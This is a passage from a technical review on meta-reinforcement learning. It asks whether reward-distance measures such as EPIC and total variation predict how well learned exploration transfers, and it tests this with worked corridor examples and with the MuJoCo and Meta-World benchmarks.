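If researchers define two tasks as related when transfer between them succeeds, no experiment can show that exploration transfers to unrelated goals. If an agent trained in mazes then explored well in a card game, the result would only show that mazes and card games are related, and if it explored poorly, that they are not. Neither result would be evidence for or against a general tendency to explore.

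This objection applies to reuse gain but not to Carroll and Seppi's comparisons of solutions, which researchers can compute from the two tasks without transferring anything. Measuring reuse gain with a different learner can also avoid the circularity. A researcher could take agents that each know how to reach one training goal but do not explore, and measure how much reward they earn on the test goal. In the corridor, agents that walk to cell 1, 2 or 4 and stay there all earn 0 when the reward is in cell 5. The test goal is then unrelated to the training goals in the sense that reusing a finished solution earns nothing, and the experiment can still test whether an exploring agent finds it.

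### Learned embeddings of tasks

When an environment has too many states to list and compare one by one, many researchers train a neural network to turn each task into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and compare the embeddings.

Zhang and Qian (2025), in *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to agents that have to find out which task they are in. They observe that an agent learns little by trying to reconstruct a reward it rarely receives, so their method, SimBelief, gives the agent two *beliefs*, which are probability distributions over embeddings that the agent updates as it collects experience. One belief captures the details of the current task, and the other, called the latent belief, captures how the task resembles others.

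SimBelief trains the latent belief so that the distance between two tasks' beliefs matches the sum of three differences:

- the difference between the rewards that the network predicts in the two tasks,
- the earth mover's type of distance between the next states that it predicts,
- the difference between the actions that it infers from a state and the state that follows.

The first two come from bisimulation. Zhang and Qian added the third to preserve information about what the agent can control. The agent's policy receives an equal mixture of both beliefs.

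Zhang and Qian tested SimBelief on six simulated tasks in which rewards are rare. A two-legged robot with random body properties and a running "cheetah" have to reach a target speed, a point has to find a goal on a semicircle, and a robot arm has to reach a position, push a cube, or pick it up and place it. The agent gets two or three episodes to adapt. Over three random seeds, SimBelief did better than five other meta-RL methods, including RL². Zhang and Qian plot these results but don't give them in a table. Freezing the latent part of the network made the agent worse on all six tasks, especially on pushing and placing the cube.

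They also tested goals outside the training range. In training, the point's goals lay on a semicircle of radius 1, and the agent was rewarded within 0.3 of the goal. Some tests used a radius of 1.2. If the margin was still 0.3, an agent walking along the old semicircle would pass within 0.2 of every new goal and get the reward without searching anywhere new. The cheetah trained on target speeds from 0 to 3 with a margin of 0.5, so no speed above 3.5 ever earned a reward. Some test targets were between 4 and 5, so the cheetah had to run faster than 3.5 to earn a reward. SimBelief adapted better than the other methods in both environments, but only the cheetah had to go beyond behavior that training had rewarded.

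Zhang and Qian prove that a small distance between latent beliefs implies similar returns under the same policy, assuming the belief contains enough information about how the two tasks differ. Training encourages this only for the training tasks. Suppose a network learns embeddings in the corridor with a reward of 1 in cell 1, 2, 4 or 5. It can tell these tasks apart by recording only which cell gives a nonzero reward. A test task with −1 in cell 2 could then get the same embedding as the training task with 1 in cell 2, although the EPIC distance between their rewards is 1. A small distance in a learned embedding may therefore mean that two tasks are alike, or that training never required the network to distinguish them.

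*FAST* (Capurso, Piccoli and Bacciu, 2025) measures task similarity with embeddings built from images and text. A simulated car that has learned several driving tasks, such as passing through a roundabout, must now learn a racetrack. One network compresses four consecutive video frames into a list of 128 numbers, and the language model BERT turns a short description of the task into a second list. FAST joins the two lists into one embedding and computes its cosine similarity with each old task's embedding. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the matching old policy drives the car for a while, and the new policy learns from the resulting data.

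The table gives average rewards with their standard deviations. All agents that learned from scratch had 10 million training steps.

| Track and training steps for FAST | From scratch | FAST, frames only | FAST, frames and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana (oval), 10 million | 55 ± 90 | 54 ± 68 | 108 ± 192 |
| Racetrack, 10 million | 208 ± 70 | 231 ± 68 | 230 ± 60 |
| Racetrack, 2 million | | 160 ± 88 | 214 ± 64 |
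| Longer custom track, 10 million | 209 ± 74 | 220 ± 43 | 196 ± 85 |
| Longer custom track, 2 million | | 171 ± 124 | 152 ± 118 |

The most impressive result is on the ordinary racetrack, where FAST with text needed only a fifth of the training to match the agent that learned from scratch. The doubled reward on the oval is less convincing because, with the 50 test episodes that Capurso and colleagues report, the difference is only about 1.8 times its standard error. All training runs also used a single random seed, so the table can't separate the effect of the method from chance.

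The similarity scores did not reliably identify the best source, either. On the oval, the frames-only version relied mostly on the highway and roundabout policies. Without further training, the highway policy earned 3.4 on the oval and the intersection policy earned 13.6, against 1.1 for random driving. All three scores are far below those of the trained agents, so immediate reward may be a poor predictor of which policy helps a learner most.

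FAST's embeddings also contain no direct information about the reward. Capurso and colleagues found that cars rocked back and forth on difficult corners, so they changed the reward to be negative whenever the car was not advancing. The track frames and task description would be the same under both reward functions. A study that relied on such embeddings could not distinguish a new goal in a familiar place from the old goal unless the written description mentioned the difference.

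### Choosing a skill by EPIC distance

A reward distance can also replace a task embedding. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* describes a robot that first practices without any task. It learns a range of skills, each with its own numerical code. It also learns a discriminator, a network that scores how well a step fits a given code, and this score serves as the reward for that skill. Given a task, the method searches for the code whose reward has the smallest EPIC distance from the task's reward, then runs that skill. The search takes no steps in the environment.

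The table compares this with trying skills out in the environment, either by testing ten evenly spaced codes or by repeatedly sampling near the best codes so far. The scores are rewards before any further training, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Smallest EPIC distance | Ten codes, tried out | Repeated search, tried out | Random skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 95.9 | 97.3 | 87.8 | 16.7 |
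| Push a block | 80.2 | 72.1 | 75.4 | 51.5 |
| Move a kettle | 105 | 89.1 | 105 | 18.7 |
| Flip a light switch | 182 | 141 | 208 | 53.7 |

EPIC did about as well as methods that needed trial runs, and far better than a random choice. Its invariance to scale and shaping mattered. In a separate comparison, the method scored 21.0 with EPIC and less than 9 with the average absolute or squared difference between rewards, and letting the simpler measures adjust the scale did not help. In a flat world where an agent moves to a target point, skills with a small EPIC distance from the task reached the target, and those with the largest distance moved directly away from it. This fits the interpretation that the maximum EPIC distance means two rewards are opposite, not unrelated.

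These results support EPIC as a way to find the nearest of many known behaviors. They are less relevant to exploration, because the method needs the task's reward function in advance, and an agent that has that function does not have to search for the goal. The skills also came from practice with the same robot in much the same workspace as the tasks.

### Tasks with different states and actions

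EPIC correlates the rewards that two functions give to the same steps, so the distance is undefined when two tasks have no steps in common, as with a corridor and a card game. STARC, compliance and several other measures in the taxonomy have the same limit. Visús and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a pair of mapping functions that translate one task's states and actions into the other's. Building these functions requires knowing how the tasks correspond.

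The EPIC distance between two tasks can depend on how their cells are mapped to each other. Suppose a second corridor has cells A to E with the reward in E. If A corresponds to cell 1 and E to cell 5, the EPIC distance from "reach cell 5" is 0. If the order is reversed, it is 0.79. Searching for the mapping with the smallest distance does not solve the problem, because every task with one rewarded cell would then be identical to every other. Any pairing that matches E with cell 5 gives a distance of 0, even if it scrambles the other four cells, because EPIC ignores which cells are neighbors.

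Far fewer mappings qualify if they must also preserve the dynamics. In the corridor, only the original order and its mirror image do, so goal 1 can match goal 5 but not goal 2. Bisimulation metrics that match actions, such as SS2, search for this kind of mapping, but they need a complete description of both tasks. Between a maze and a card game there is usually no mapping that preserves the dynamics, so the distance is large for almost any pair of goals. It then reflects the difference between the environments and gives hardly any information about whether looking around before acting would help in both.

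## Is reward distance the right measure for exploration?

The distance between two tasks' rewards can be a poor guide to whether the same search strategy works for both, even when the tasks share an environment. In the corridor, a learned search can succeed on goals far from every training goal, and it can also do badly on the goals it was trained on.

The examples below keep the two six-step episodes per trial and the reward of 1 for every step that ends in the goal cell. They also assume that the agent stays put whenever it finds a reward, even in a cell where it has never done so before, so only its search can go wrong.

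### New goals, old search

Suppose training places the reward in cell 1 or cell 5 with equal probability, and the test places it in cell 2 or cell 4. Every training reward is then at an EPIC distance of 0.79 from every test reward. The best way to search for the training goals is to go to one end and, if it is empty, walk to the other. An agent that starts in cell 3 and goes left first enters cells 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It reaches a reward in cell 2 on step 1 and a reward in cell 4 on step 5, an average of 3 steps. To search for the test goals, the agent should instead turn back at cell 2, which gets it to cell 4 on step 3 and lowers the average to 2 steps.

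The trained agent therefore finds every new goal and loses one step on average. In the first episode it earns more on the test goals than on the training goals, 4 points against 3, because the inner cells are closer to the start. Its search transfers because cells 2 and 4 lie on the way to cells 1 and 5, which the EPIC distance does not reflect.

STARC does take the layout into account, but it is symmetric, while transfer depends on which task the agent trains on. If the agent trains on cells 2 and 4 and is tested on cells 1 and 5, every distance stays the same. The best search in training now checks cell 2 and then cell 4, so the agent never learns what to do when both are empty. If it happens to go on to cell 5 in the test, and tries cell 1 in the second episode, it loses 1.5 of the 8 points that the best test search would earn per trial. If it stays in cell 4, it loses all 8.

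### Old goals, new odds

Now suppose the reward is in cell 1 in 90% of training trials and in cell 5 in the other 10%, and the test reverses these odds. Both test rewards occur in training, so each is at distance 0 from its nearest training reward. The best search in training goes left first, reaching cell 1 on step 2 and cell 5 on step 6. This search averages 2.4 steps in training but 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.6 in the test, so its first-episode return falls from 4.6 to 1.4. An agent that went right first would average 2.4 steps in the test.

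No distance between individual reward functions can detect this change, because only the frequency of each function is different.

How bad the result looks depends on what the study reports. The agent still finds the reward in every trial, so its success rate would suggest perfect transfer. If the episodes had only five steps, it would miss the reward in 90% of first episodes. In both versions it still searches, but it looks in the wrong place first. It cannot tell that the odds have changed before it reaches cell 1, so an ideal explorer with the same training would make the same mistake.

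### Distances between task distributions

*Total variation distance* measures changes in the odds. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

For a finite list of tasks, the total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each task. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no task in common. When the odds reverse, the probabilities of cells 1 and 5 each change by 0.8, so the distance is (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8.

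The total variation distance captures what the reward distances miss, but it ranks the two examples in the wrong order. It is 1 when the goals move from the ends to cells 2 and 4, yet the agent loses only one step, compared with 3.2 when the odds reverse. The distance is also 1 whenever the test goals had no chance of occurring in training, whether they are next to the old goals or at the far end of a maze.

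### Thompson sampling with the wrong prior

A small total variation distance does guarantee a small loss for some agents. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues proved this for *Thompson sampling* in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021). An agent using this method starts with a *prior*, a probability for each task it might face, and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. At every step it draws one task at random from its current probabilities and takes the action that would be best if that task were the real one. The prior is *misspecified* when the real tasks come from a different distribution.

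Their main setting is the *bandit*, in which an agent chooses among the same actions in each of H rounds and has no position to keep track of. Let B be the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. Then

|reward with the right prior − reward with the wrong prior| ≤ 2H² × TV × B,

where both rewards are expected totals over the H rounds. The theorem makes no assumption about the form of the priors, and the number of actions doesn't matter.

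The proof compares two agents, one with each prior, that face the same tasks. In any round, their updated probabilities differ on average by at most twice the total variation distance (TV) between the priors. Each agent chooses its action from a single random draw, so the probability that they choose differently is no larger than that. Over H rounds, the probability that their histories ever diverge is at most 2H × TV. A divergence can lower reward by at most B per round, or BH in total, so the bound is 2BH² × TV. For algorithms that take n draws per round, the bound is n times as large.

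We can turn the corridor into a bandit by letting the agent check any cell directly in each of six rounds. With the odds reversed, the bound allows a loss of 2 × 36 × 0.8 = 57.6, although no agent can earn more than 6. The actual loss is 0.64, because the agent knows where the reward is after one wrong check. In general, the bound is useful only when the total variation distance is below 1/(2H), or about 0.08 here.

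Simchowitz and colleagues show that the H² factor is unavoidable in the worst case, but they call the prior in their example "rather contrived". In it, one of many ordinary actions gives a reward of nearly 1 and the others give almost nothing. An extra action has a tiny probability ε of being the best. Otherwise, its reward is very small, but the exact amount identifies the good ordinary action. With the right prior, the Thompson sampler occasionally tries the extra action because it might be the best, and so finds the good ordinary one. With a prior that rules out the extra action being the best, the sampler never tries it and has to guess. The two priors are only ε apart, but the difference in reward is about εH²/2. An agent that valued information would try the extra action at once under either prior.

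The same contrast appears when the goals move to cells 2 and 4. In the bandit version, a Thompson sampler with a prior on cells 1 and 5 checks both and finds nothing, an outcome with zero probability under its prior. If it then falls back on the prior, an option that Simchowitz and colleagues mention for such cases, it keeps checking cells 1 and 5 and earns nothing. In the corridor, the agent has to walk to reach cells 1 and 5, so it finds the new goals on the way.

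The theory extends to tasks with positions and hidden states, including the corridor, but it requires an agent's choices to change gradually as its probabilities change. The best search doesn't meet this requirement, because its first move switches from left to right when the probability of cell 1 falls from 51% to 49%.

A simpler argument limits how far the best training search can fall short of the best test search. For any fixed search, let G be the difference between its highest and lowest return per trial. Changing the odds changes its average return by at most TV × G, where TV is the total variation distance. The best training search can lose that much in the test, and the best test search can gain that much, so the shortfall is at most 2 × TV × G. When the odds reverse, both searches earn between 6 and 10 points per trial, so G is 4 and the limit is 6.4, twice the actual loss of 3.2.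 For held-out goals, where TV is 1, the limit is 2G, which is too large to rule out any outcome.

### Information-theoretic bounds

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, objects that total variation treats the environment as a black box, since it lumps together changes in the starting state, the dynamics and the reward. Liu uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which for a list of tasks is

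D = Σ P(task) × ln(P(task)/Q(task)),

with P for training and Q for testing. Unlike total variation, it splits into parts. Liu bounds it by the divergence between the starting states plus, for each step of an episode, the largest combined divergence in dynamics and reward. A researcher can then see which part of the task caused the trouble. In the corridor, where only the location of the reward changes, the split adds nothing.

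The theorem assumes that a learner trains on n tasks drawn independently from P, with finitely many states, actions and steps and with rewards between 0 and 1. Training produces shared parameters, from which the learner derives a separate policy for each task. The theorem limits the gap between the average return on the training tasks and the expected return on the test tasks:

gap ≤ (√(2D) + √(2I₁/n) + √(2I₂)) / (1 − γ).

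I₁ is the information that the shared parameters contain about the particular training tasks. Its term shrinks as the number of tasks, n, grows, provided I₁ grows more slowly than n. I₂ is the average information that each adapted policy contains about its own task. Liu points out that the I₂ term stays above zero even with infinitely many training tasks.

When the odds reverse, D is 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76, and the first term alone is about 19, although no return can exceed 10 with γ = 0.9. When the goals move to cells 2 and 4, D is infinite, but the agent earns more in the test than in training, so the actual gap is negative.

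The bound can be uninformative even when nothing changes between training and test. With two equally likely goals, a policy fully adapted to its task contains ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information about that task, so the last term is about 11.8. This information makes the bound looser, although the purpose of exploration is to obtain it.

Liu acknowledges that the divergence can be unbounded and offers a second theorem for agents that train on a broad set of tasks and are tested on a subset of them. The theorem suggests that adding training tasks unrelated to the test tasks may not help and can weaken the guarantee. By design, it does not cover goals that never occurred in training.

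### Where the information lies

A test can also change where the agent finds out which task it has. Suppose a lamp in cell 2 shows whether the reward is in cell 1 or cell 5, each with probability one half. The best search steps left, reads the lamp and goes to the correct end, which takes 3 steps on average. If the test moves the lamp to cell 4, the reward functions and their probabilities stay the same, but the trained agent steps left and finds no lamp. At best it continues to cell 1 and then, if needed, goes to cell 5, which takes 4 steps on average. It may do worse, because training never put it in this situation.

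Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, whose first author is not the Liu of the previous bounds, built a method around the difference between finding information and using it. They observe that agents struggle to learn both from the reward alone. Reading the lamp earns nothing until the agent knows how to act on what it shows, and the agent can't learn to act on it until it reads the lamp. Their method, DREAM, trains the two abilities separately:

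1. Every training task has a label. One network turns the label into a short code, and a policy that sees the code learns to pursue the reward, so it can learn the task without exploring.
2. A penalty on the amount of information in the code removes whatever this policy doesn't need, such as the color of the walls.
3. A second policy learns to explore. At each step, it earns the increase in the log-probability that another network assigns to the correct code, given what the agent has seen so far, minus a small cost.
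4. In the test there is no label. The agent explores for one episode, the network infers the code from what it saw, and the first policy uses that code.

In the corridor with the lamp, the code only has to distinguish left from right. The exploring policy earns ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for stepping onto the lamp's cell and nothing for exploring further. Liu and colleagues prove that the two policies together earn as much as an agent that knows the task from the start, provided the networks are flexible enough, the exploration episode is long enough and the agent can't get permanently stuck in the environment. The guarantee is for tasks from the training distribution.

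The DREAM experiments used small worlds designed to separate information from reward. In one, four colored buses each lead to a place near one of four possible goals, and gray buses lead to useless places. The destinations change from problem to problem, while the reward for reaching a given goal stays the same. An EPIC distance between two such problems would be 0, even though an agent has to explore each of them. DREAM learned to ride the colored buses and ignore the gray ones. Without the information penalty, it wasted its exploration on the gray buses. When a map showed the destinations, DREAM went to the map. In a 3D world with images as input, the agent had to walk around a barrier to read a sign with the color of the right object. Only DREAM learned to do this. The other trained methods avoided all the objects, since choosing a wrong one lost them a point, and scored close to 0.

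These results come from three random seeds per method, in worlds designed to show the difference. They also show why a bound on Thompson sampling is of limited use here. In the bus world, a Thompson sampler guesses a set of destinations and takes the bus that would reach its goal if that guess were right. Even with perfect probabilities, it never visits the map, because no guess gives it a reason to.

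However, well-targeted exploration can transfer worse than a thorough search. Suppose there is no lamp, the training rewards are in cells 1 and 5, and reward in the first episode does not count. A DREAM agent then only has to check cell 1, since if that is empty the reward must be in cell 5. If the test reward is in cell 4, the agent finds cell 1 empty and heads for cell 5 in the second episode. The policy that pursues the reward responds only to the agent's position and the code, so the agent walks through cell 4 without stopping and earns 1 point out of 6. When reward in the first episode counted, training on the same two cells produced a search of the whole corridor.

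Zhang and Qian raise a related objection to training with task labels. They argue that labels limit how well an agent adapts to tasks outside the training distribution, where it has to work out the task from its own experience.

### A distance for exploration

A distance designed for exploration would measure how much an agent loses by searching the test tasks in the way that was best for the training tasks. If π_P and π_Q are the best policies for the training and test distributions, and J_Q is the average return per trial on the test tasks, the distance is

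Δ(P → Q) = J_Q(π_Q) − J_Q(π_P).

This is the idea behind best-response distance, applied to distributions of hidden tasks instead of single known rewards. The table compares it with the other measures. A range means that several policies do equally well in training but differently in the test. Total variation here treats the lamp's position as part of the task.

| Change between training and test | EPIC distance to nearest training reward | Total variation | Points lost per trial |
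|---|---|---|---|
| Goals move from the ends to cells 2 and 4 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| Goals move from cells 2 and 4 to the ends | 0.79 | 1 | 1.5 to 8 |
| Odds of cells 1 and 5 reverse | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Lamp moves from cell 2 to cell 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 to 9 |

The range of test scores among agents that learned the best search matters as much as the size of their loss. When the goals move from the ends to cells 2 and 4, these agents all lose exactly 1 point, whether or not they have any general tendency to explore, so training has already settled the result. When the goals move outward, an agent that keeps looking after finding cells 2 and 4 empty does far better than one that stops. Training favored neither behavior, so this test can reveal whether an agent has learned something more general than its training required.

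The obvious objection to Δ is that calculating it requires solving both sets of tasks. The best search depends on everything the agent has seen so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the trial. One can work out the best search by hand in a five-cell corridor, but not in a 3D world with images. Researchers could train agents to approximate the two searches, but this training often fails. In the bus world, two methods that learned exploration and exploitation together did no better than an agent that doesn't explore. A distance calculated from such agents would mostly reflect the weakness of the training method.

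Using the studied agent itself in place of π_P would make the measure circular, like reuse gain.

To save compute in the test half of the calculation, a researcher can train an ordinary agent on each test task, tell it where the goal is, and use its return as the reference instead of finding the best search for the test tasks. No search can beat an agent that is told the goal's location, so this method never underestimates the loss. When the goals move to cells 2 and 4, the informed agent earns 6 points in the first episode and the trained searcher earns 4, so the estimated loss is 2 instead of 1. When the odds reverse, the estimate is 3.6 instead of 3.2.

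The training half is harder to replace. One approximation is to train several agents with different methods and random seeds, then keep those that score equally well on the training tasks and close to the best known score. The spread of their test scores roughly indicates how much of their behavior the training did not determine, though it will be too narrow if all the methods share a bias.

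## Are the held-out goals in standard simulated benchmarks new?

Most simulated tests of adaptation use a few families of tasks in which the robot stays the same and only a number or a position in the reward changes. In the physics simulator MuJoCo, a two-legged "cheetah" runs at a given speed or in a given direction, and a four-legged "ant" walks to a given point. In another family, a dot moves to a point on a plane. Many later studies took their versions of these tasks from the 2017 MAML experiments or from the code of PEARL, a 2019 method that infers the current task from recorded steps. Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark on which Grigsby and colleagues tested MetaBFM, has more varied tasks.

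The table gives the main part of each reward. The cheetah and ant rewards also include small penalties, for example for control effort.

| Test set | Reward per step | What varies | Where the test tasks come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | −\|speed − target\| | Target speed, from 0 to 2 (MAML) or 0 to 3 (PEARL) | The same range |
| Cheetah, direction | Speed forward, or speed backward | Which of the two | The same two tasks |
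| Ant, goal position | Minus the distance to the goal, added up over the two axes | Goal within 3 units of the start | The same disc |
| 2D navigation | Minus the squared distance to the goal | Goal in a unit square | The same square |
| Meta-World ML1 | Up to 10, depending on progress | Positions of object and goal | New positions in the same region |
| Meta-World ML10 and ML45 | Up to 10, depending on progress | The kind of task, plus positions | Five kinds of task left out of training |

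In every row except the last, the test tasks fall inside the training range. The cheetah direction family has only two tasks, and the agent trains on both, so there is nothing to hold out.

### How close a new target speed is to the old ones

PEARL's code draws 130 target speeds at random between 0 and 3, trains on 100 of them and tests on the other 30. A test speed is typically about 0.015 from the nearest training speed. An agent running at that training speed would lose about 0.015 reward per step, while an agent standing still would lose up to 3. The EPIC distance between the test reward and the nearest training reward is below 0.02 if the coverage distribution weights all speeds from 0 to 3 equally.

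EPIC can also make two members of this family look very different. If the target speeds are 1 and 2, speed is part of the next state, and there is no control penalty, each reward depends only on the next state, so canonicalization just subtracts a constant. For speeds spread evenly from 0 to 3, each reward has an average of −5/6 and a variance of 11/36, and the average of their product is 11/18. The covariance is 11/18 − 25/36 = −1/12, which gives a correlation of −3/11 and an EPIC distance of √(7/11) ≈ 0.80. EPIC therefore places running at speed 2 further from running at speed 1 than an unrelated goal would be. Including the usual control penalty leaves the distance at 0.80.

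If the coverage stops at a speed of 0.5, as it might when the steps come from an untrained cheetah that mostly twitches in place, both rewards rise at the same rate as speed increases. They therefore differ only by a constant, and their distance is 0. The table shows other ranges, along with the average absolute difference between the two rewards.

| Speeds covered | EPIC distance | Average absolute difference |
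|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 to 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 0 to 3 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.11 | 0.95 |

The last row is an exception to the rule of thumb that broad coverage makes rewards look too different. Both rewards fall together above a speed of 2, so they look more alike when the coverage includes more fast running. A simulated cheetah can learn to run at 10 or faster, so none of these ranges is unrealistic.

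The right-hand column is the distance between two tasks defined in *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025), a recent meta-RL paper. It adds the average absolute difference between the tasks' rewards to a weighted earth mover's distance between their next states. The next states are the same here, so only the reward term counts. On slow steps this distance is at its highest while EPIC is at zero, because EPIC removes the constant and this distance keeps it.

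An agent that has to find out which task it is in can use the constant to do so. A cheetah standing still gets −1 per step if the target speed is 1 and −2 if it is 2. At any speed below the target, the target equals the current speed minus the reward (after adding back the control penalty, which depends only on the agent's action), so the first reward reveals the task. A held-out target speed is new in the sense that the exact number didn't occur in training, but the agent doesn't have to search for it.

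### Directions

Running forward and running backward have opposite rewards, so their EPIC distance is 1 if speed is part of the next state. But the simulator calculates speed from the change in position during a step. If position is part of the state, the reward for running forward is the new position minus the old one, divided by the length of the step. With a discount factor of 1, this is pure potential shaping, like the bonus for moving right in the corridor. Canonicalization removes it and leaves only the control penalty, which is the same in both directions, so the EPIC distance between the two goals is 0. With a discount factor just below 1, canonicalization also leaves a small remainder proportional to the new position, and the distance depends on the size of that remainder relative to the penalty.

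The agent's whole goal is its total displacement over a 200-step episode, which neither number describes. The agent can tell which of the two goals it has from whether its first movement is rewarded or penalized.

Some studies do leave directions out of training. Kim and colleagues train an ant on four running directions and test it on twelve around the full circle. In the usual version of this task, the reward is the ant's speed along the target direction. If the coverage contains movement in all directions equally, the EPIC distance between two directions that differ by an angle θ is sin(θ/2), which is 0.38 for 45 degrees and 0.71 for a right angle. A test direction can therefore be a substantial distance from the nearest training direction, but its distance to the span of the training rewards is always zero, because the ant's speed northeast is a weighted sum of its speeds north and east.

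An ant that can run north and east may still be unable to run southwest. A reward can be in the span while the old policies are useless for it, as with the training goals in cells 1 to 4 of the corridor. If the ant fails the test because it doesn't know how to run southwest, we could infer little about whether it had looked for the right direction.

### Goal positions

In two-dimensional navigation, the overlap with training is exact. Expanding the squared distance gives a term in the dot's position that is the same for all goals, a term linear in the goal's position, and a constant for each goal. A weighted average of several goals' rewards is therefore the reward for the weighted average of the goals, up to a constant.

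For example, suppose the training goals are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the test goal is at (0.25, 0.25). Half of the first reward plus a quarter of each of the others equals the test reward minus 0.375 at every point on the plane. For any goal inside the triangle, some positive weights likewise give the test reward up to a constant. The training process draws thousands of goals from the square, so almost every test goal lies within some triangle of training goals.

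The distance between individual goals can again be large. With the dot's positions spread evenly over the square, the EPIC distance is 0.97 between goals in opposite corners and 0.68 between goals in neighboring corners. A study that trained an agent on one corner and tested it on the opposite one could report a distance close to the maximum, even though the two tasks differ only in the goal's coordinates.

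The agent can also calculate where the goal is. Each reward gives the dot's distance from the goal, and the distances from three points that are not on one line determine a position on a plane. An agent that used its rewards well would therefore know the goal after three steps of the 100-step episode. Each step moves the dot at most 0.1 in each direction.

Kim and colleagues built a harder version of the ant task, with training goals in an inner region and an outer region and test goals outside both. The training and test distributions share no tasks, so the total variation distance between them is 1. How new the test goals are still depends on the layout. If a test goal lies in the gap between the two regions, an ant walks past it on the way to an outer goal, as the agent in the corridor passes cells 2 and 4 on its way to the ends.

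These tasks demand exploration only when the reward is sparse. In Zhang and Qian's experiments, the cheetah earned nothing until its speed was within 0.5 of the target. With a target of 2.5, it has to reach a speed of 2 before it earns any reward, and until then its experience is the same as it would be for any higher target. If the targets range from 0 to 3, it could learn to speed up gradually until the reward appears, a single search that works for every target in the range. The sparse reward tests whether the agent searches, but the held-out speeds are no further from the training speeds than with a dense reward. Within the training range, the agent isn't searching for anything it didn't search for in training.

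### Meta-World

Meta-World's designers created the benchmark because they considered task families like the cheetah's target speeds too narrow. They argued that an agent that has only practiced running at different speeds cannot learn to pick up entirely new tasks faster. The benchmark has 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, hammering a nail or placing a puck on a shelf.

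The tasks share one format, which McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Meta-World+*. The agent receives 39 numbers, including the gripper's position, how far it is open, and the positions and orientations of up to two objects, for the current and previous steps. The last three numbers are the goal's coordinates, which the benchmark replaces with zeros in its meta-RL tests so that the agent has to infer them. An action consists of four numbers, three for moving the gripper and one for its fingers.

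Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions* set out the three meta-RL tests. ML1 uses a single task, such as reaching, with 50 random positions for training and 10 others for testing. ML10 trains on 10 kinds of task and ML45 on 45, and each tests on 5 kinds that were not in training. (The project's README, as published by the Farama Foundation on GitHub, lists only 3 test tasks for ML10.)

ML1's goal positions can be very close together. In the code for the reaching task, goals lie in a 20 by 10 by 25 centimeter box, and an attempt succeeds if the gripper comes within 5 centimeters of the goal. With 50 training goals spread at random through that box, about 95% of new goals lie within 5 centimeters of a training goal. An agent that could reach only its 50 training goals could therefore succeed on nearly every test goal. It would still have to find out which of the 50 to move to, which does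 test adaptation, but it wouldn't need to move anywhere new.

ML10 and ML45 contain different kinds of task, but according to the documentation, the designers picked the training tasks for their "structural similarity to the test tasks". In ML10, the agent learns to close a drawer and open a door, and is tested on opening a drawer and closing a door. Reversed goals like these can be far from the originals on a scale such as EPIC's, even though they follow directly from them.

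The five held-out tasks that *Meta-World* lists for ML45 are inserting the hand into a hole, closing a box, locking a door, unlocking a door, and picking an object from a bin. The rewards for nearly all of the 50 tasks combine a few terms, which reward the gripper for approaching the object, grasping it, and bringing it closer to its target. The table shows which of these terms appear in the current reward for each held-out task, and a training task that uses the same ones.

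| Held-out task | What the arm does | Reach | Grasp | Move to target | Similar training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from bin | Moves a puck from one bin to another | yes | yes | yes | Pick and place |
| Close box | Puts a lid on a box | yes | yes | yes | Place on shelf |
| Insert hand | Lowers a small block into a hole | yes | yes | yes | Insert peg |
| Lock door | Turns a lock one way | yes | no | yes | Turn dial |
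| Unlock door | Turns the lock the other way | yes | no | yes | Turn faucet |

ML45 holds out new environments more than new goals. Every term in the held-out rewards also occurs in the training rewards, in the same combinations. The held-out tasks differ in the object these terms refer to and in how it moves when the gripper touches it. For example, a lock turns instead of sliding like a puck.

One could compute an EPIC distance between two Meta-World rewards, because all 50 tasks use the same 39-number observation format, but the result would be hard to interpret. The slots for "first object" hold a puck in one task and a lid in another, so the calculation would treat moving a puck and moving a lid as the same event. For two rewards of the same form, it would detect a difference in targets but miss any difference between the objects. DARD and STARC need a single set of dynamics, which a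 shared observation format does not provide.

### Two sets of rewards under one name

Meta-World's rewards have changed since it appeared. Its designers based the original rewards, now called V1, on a single reward for picking up an object and placing it at a target behind a wall. That reward led the gripper through a fixed sequence of stages: move above the object, descend, close the fingers, rise high enough to clear any walls, move above the goal, and lower the object. The designers adapted it to the other tasks by removing the stages each task didn't need, which left only the approach for the reaching task.

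At some point a second set, V2, replaced the first without a clear record of the change. McLean and colleagues describe it as built from "fuzzy" conditions. Each condition, such as "the gripper is near the object", gets a value between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly to 1 as the arm satisfies it. The reward joins the values with a weighted sum, which works like "or", or with the Hamacher product, which works like "and":

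H(a, b) = ab / (a + b − ab).

If the arm fully satisfies one condition, a = 1 and the product is b, so a finished stage no longer affects the reward. If both conditions are at 0.5, the product is 0.33. The code multiplies the product by 10.

For the pick-and-place task, V1 rewards start slightly below zero and reach about 1,200 at success, while V2 rewards run from 0 to 10. EPIC is unaffected by this difference in scale, but the two functions also differ in shape, which does affect it.

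V1's original reward also complicates any reward distance because it depended on earlier steps. It recorded whether the gripper had already closed on the object and used that record in later stages. EPIC, DARD and STARC compare functions of a single step, so they are undefined for such a reward unless the record becomes part of the state. For V2, the designers required that no reward depend on earlier states or hidden variables.

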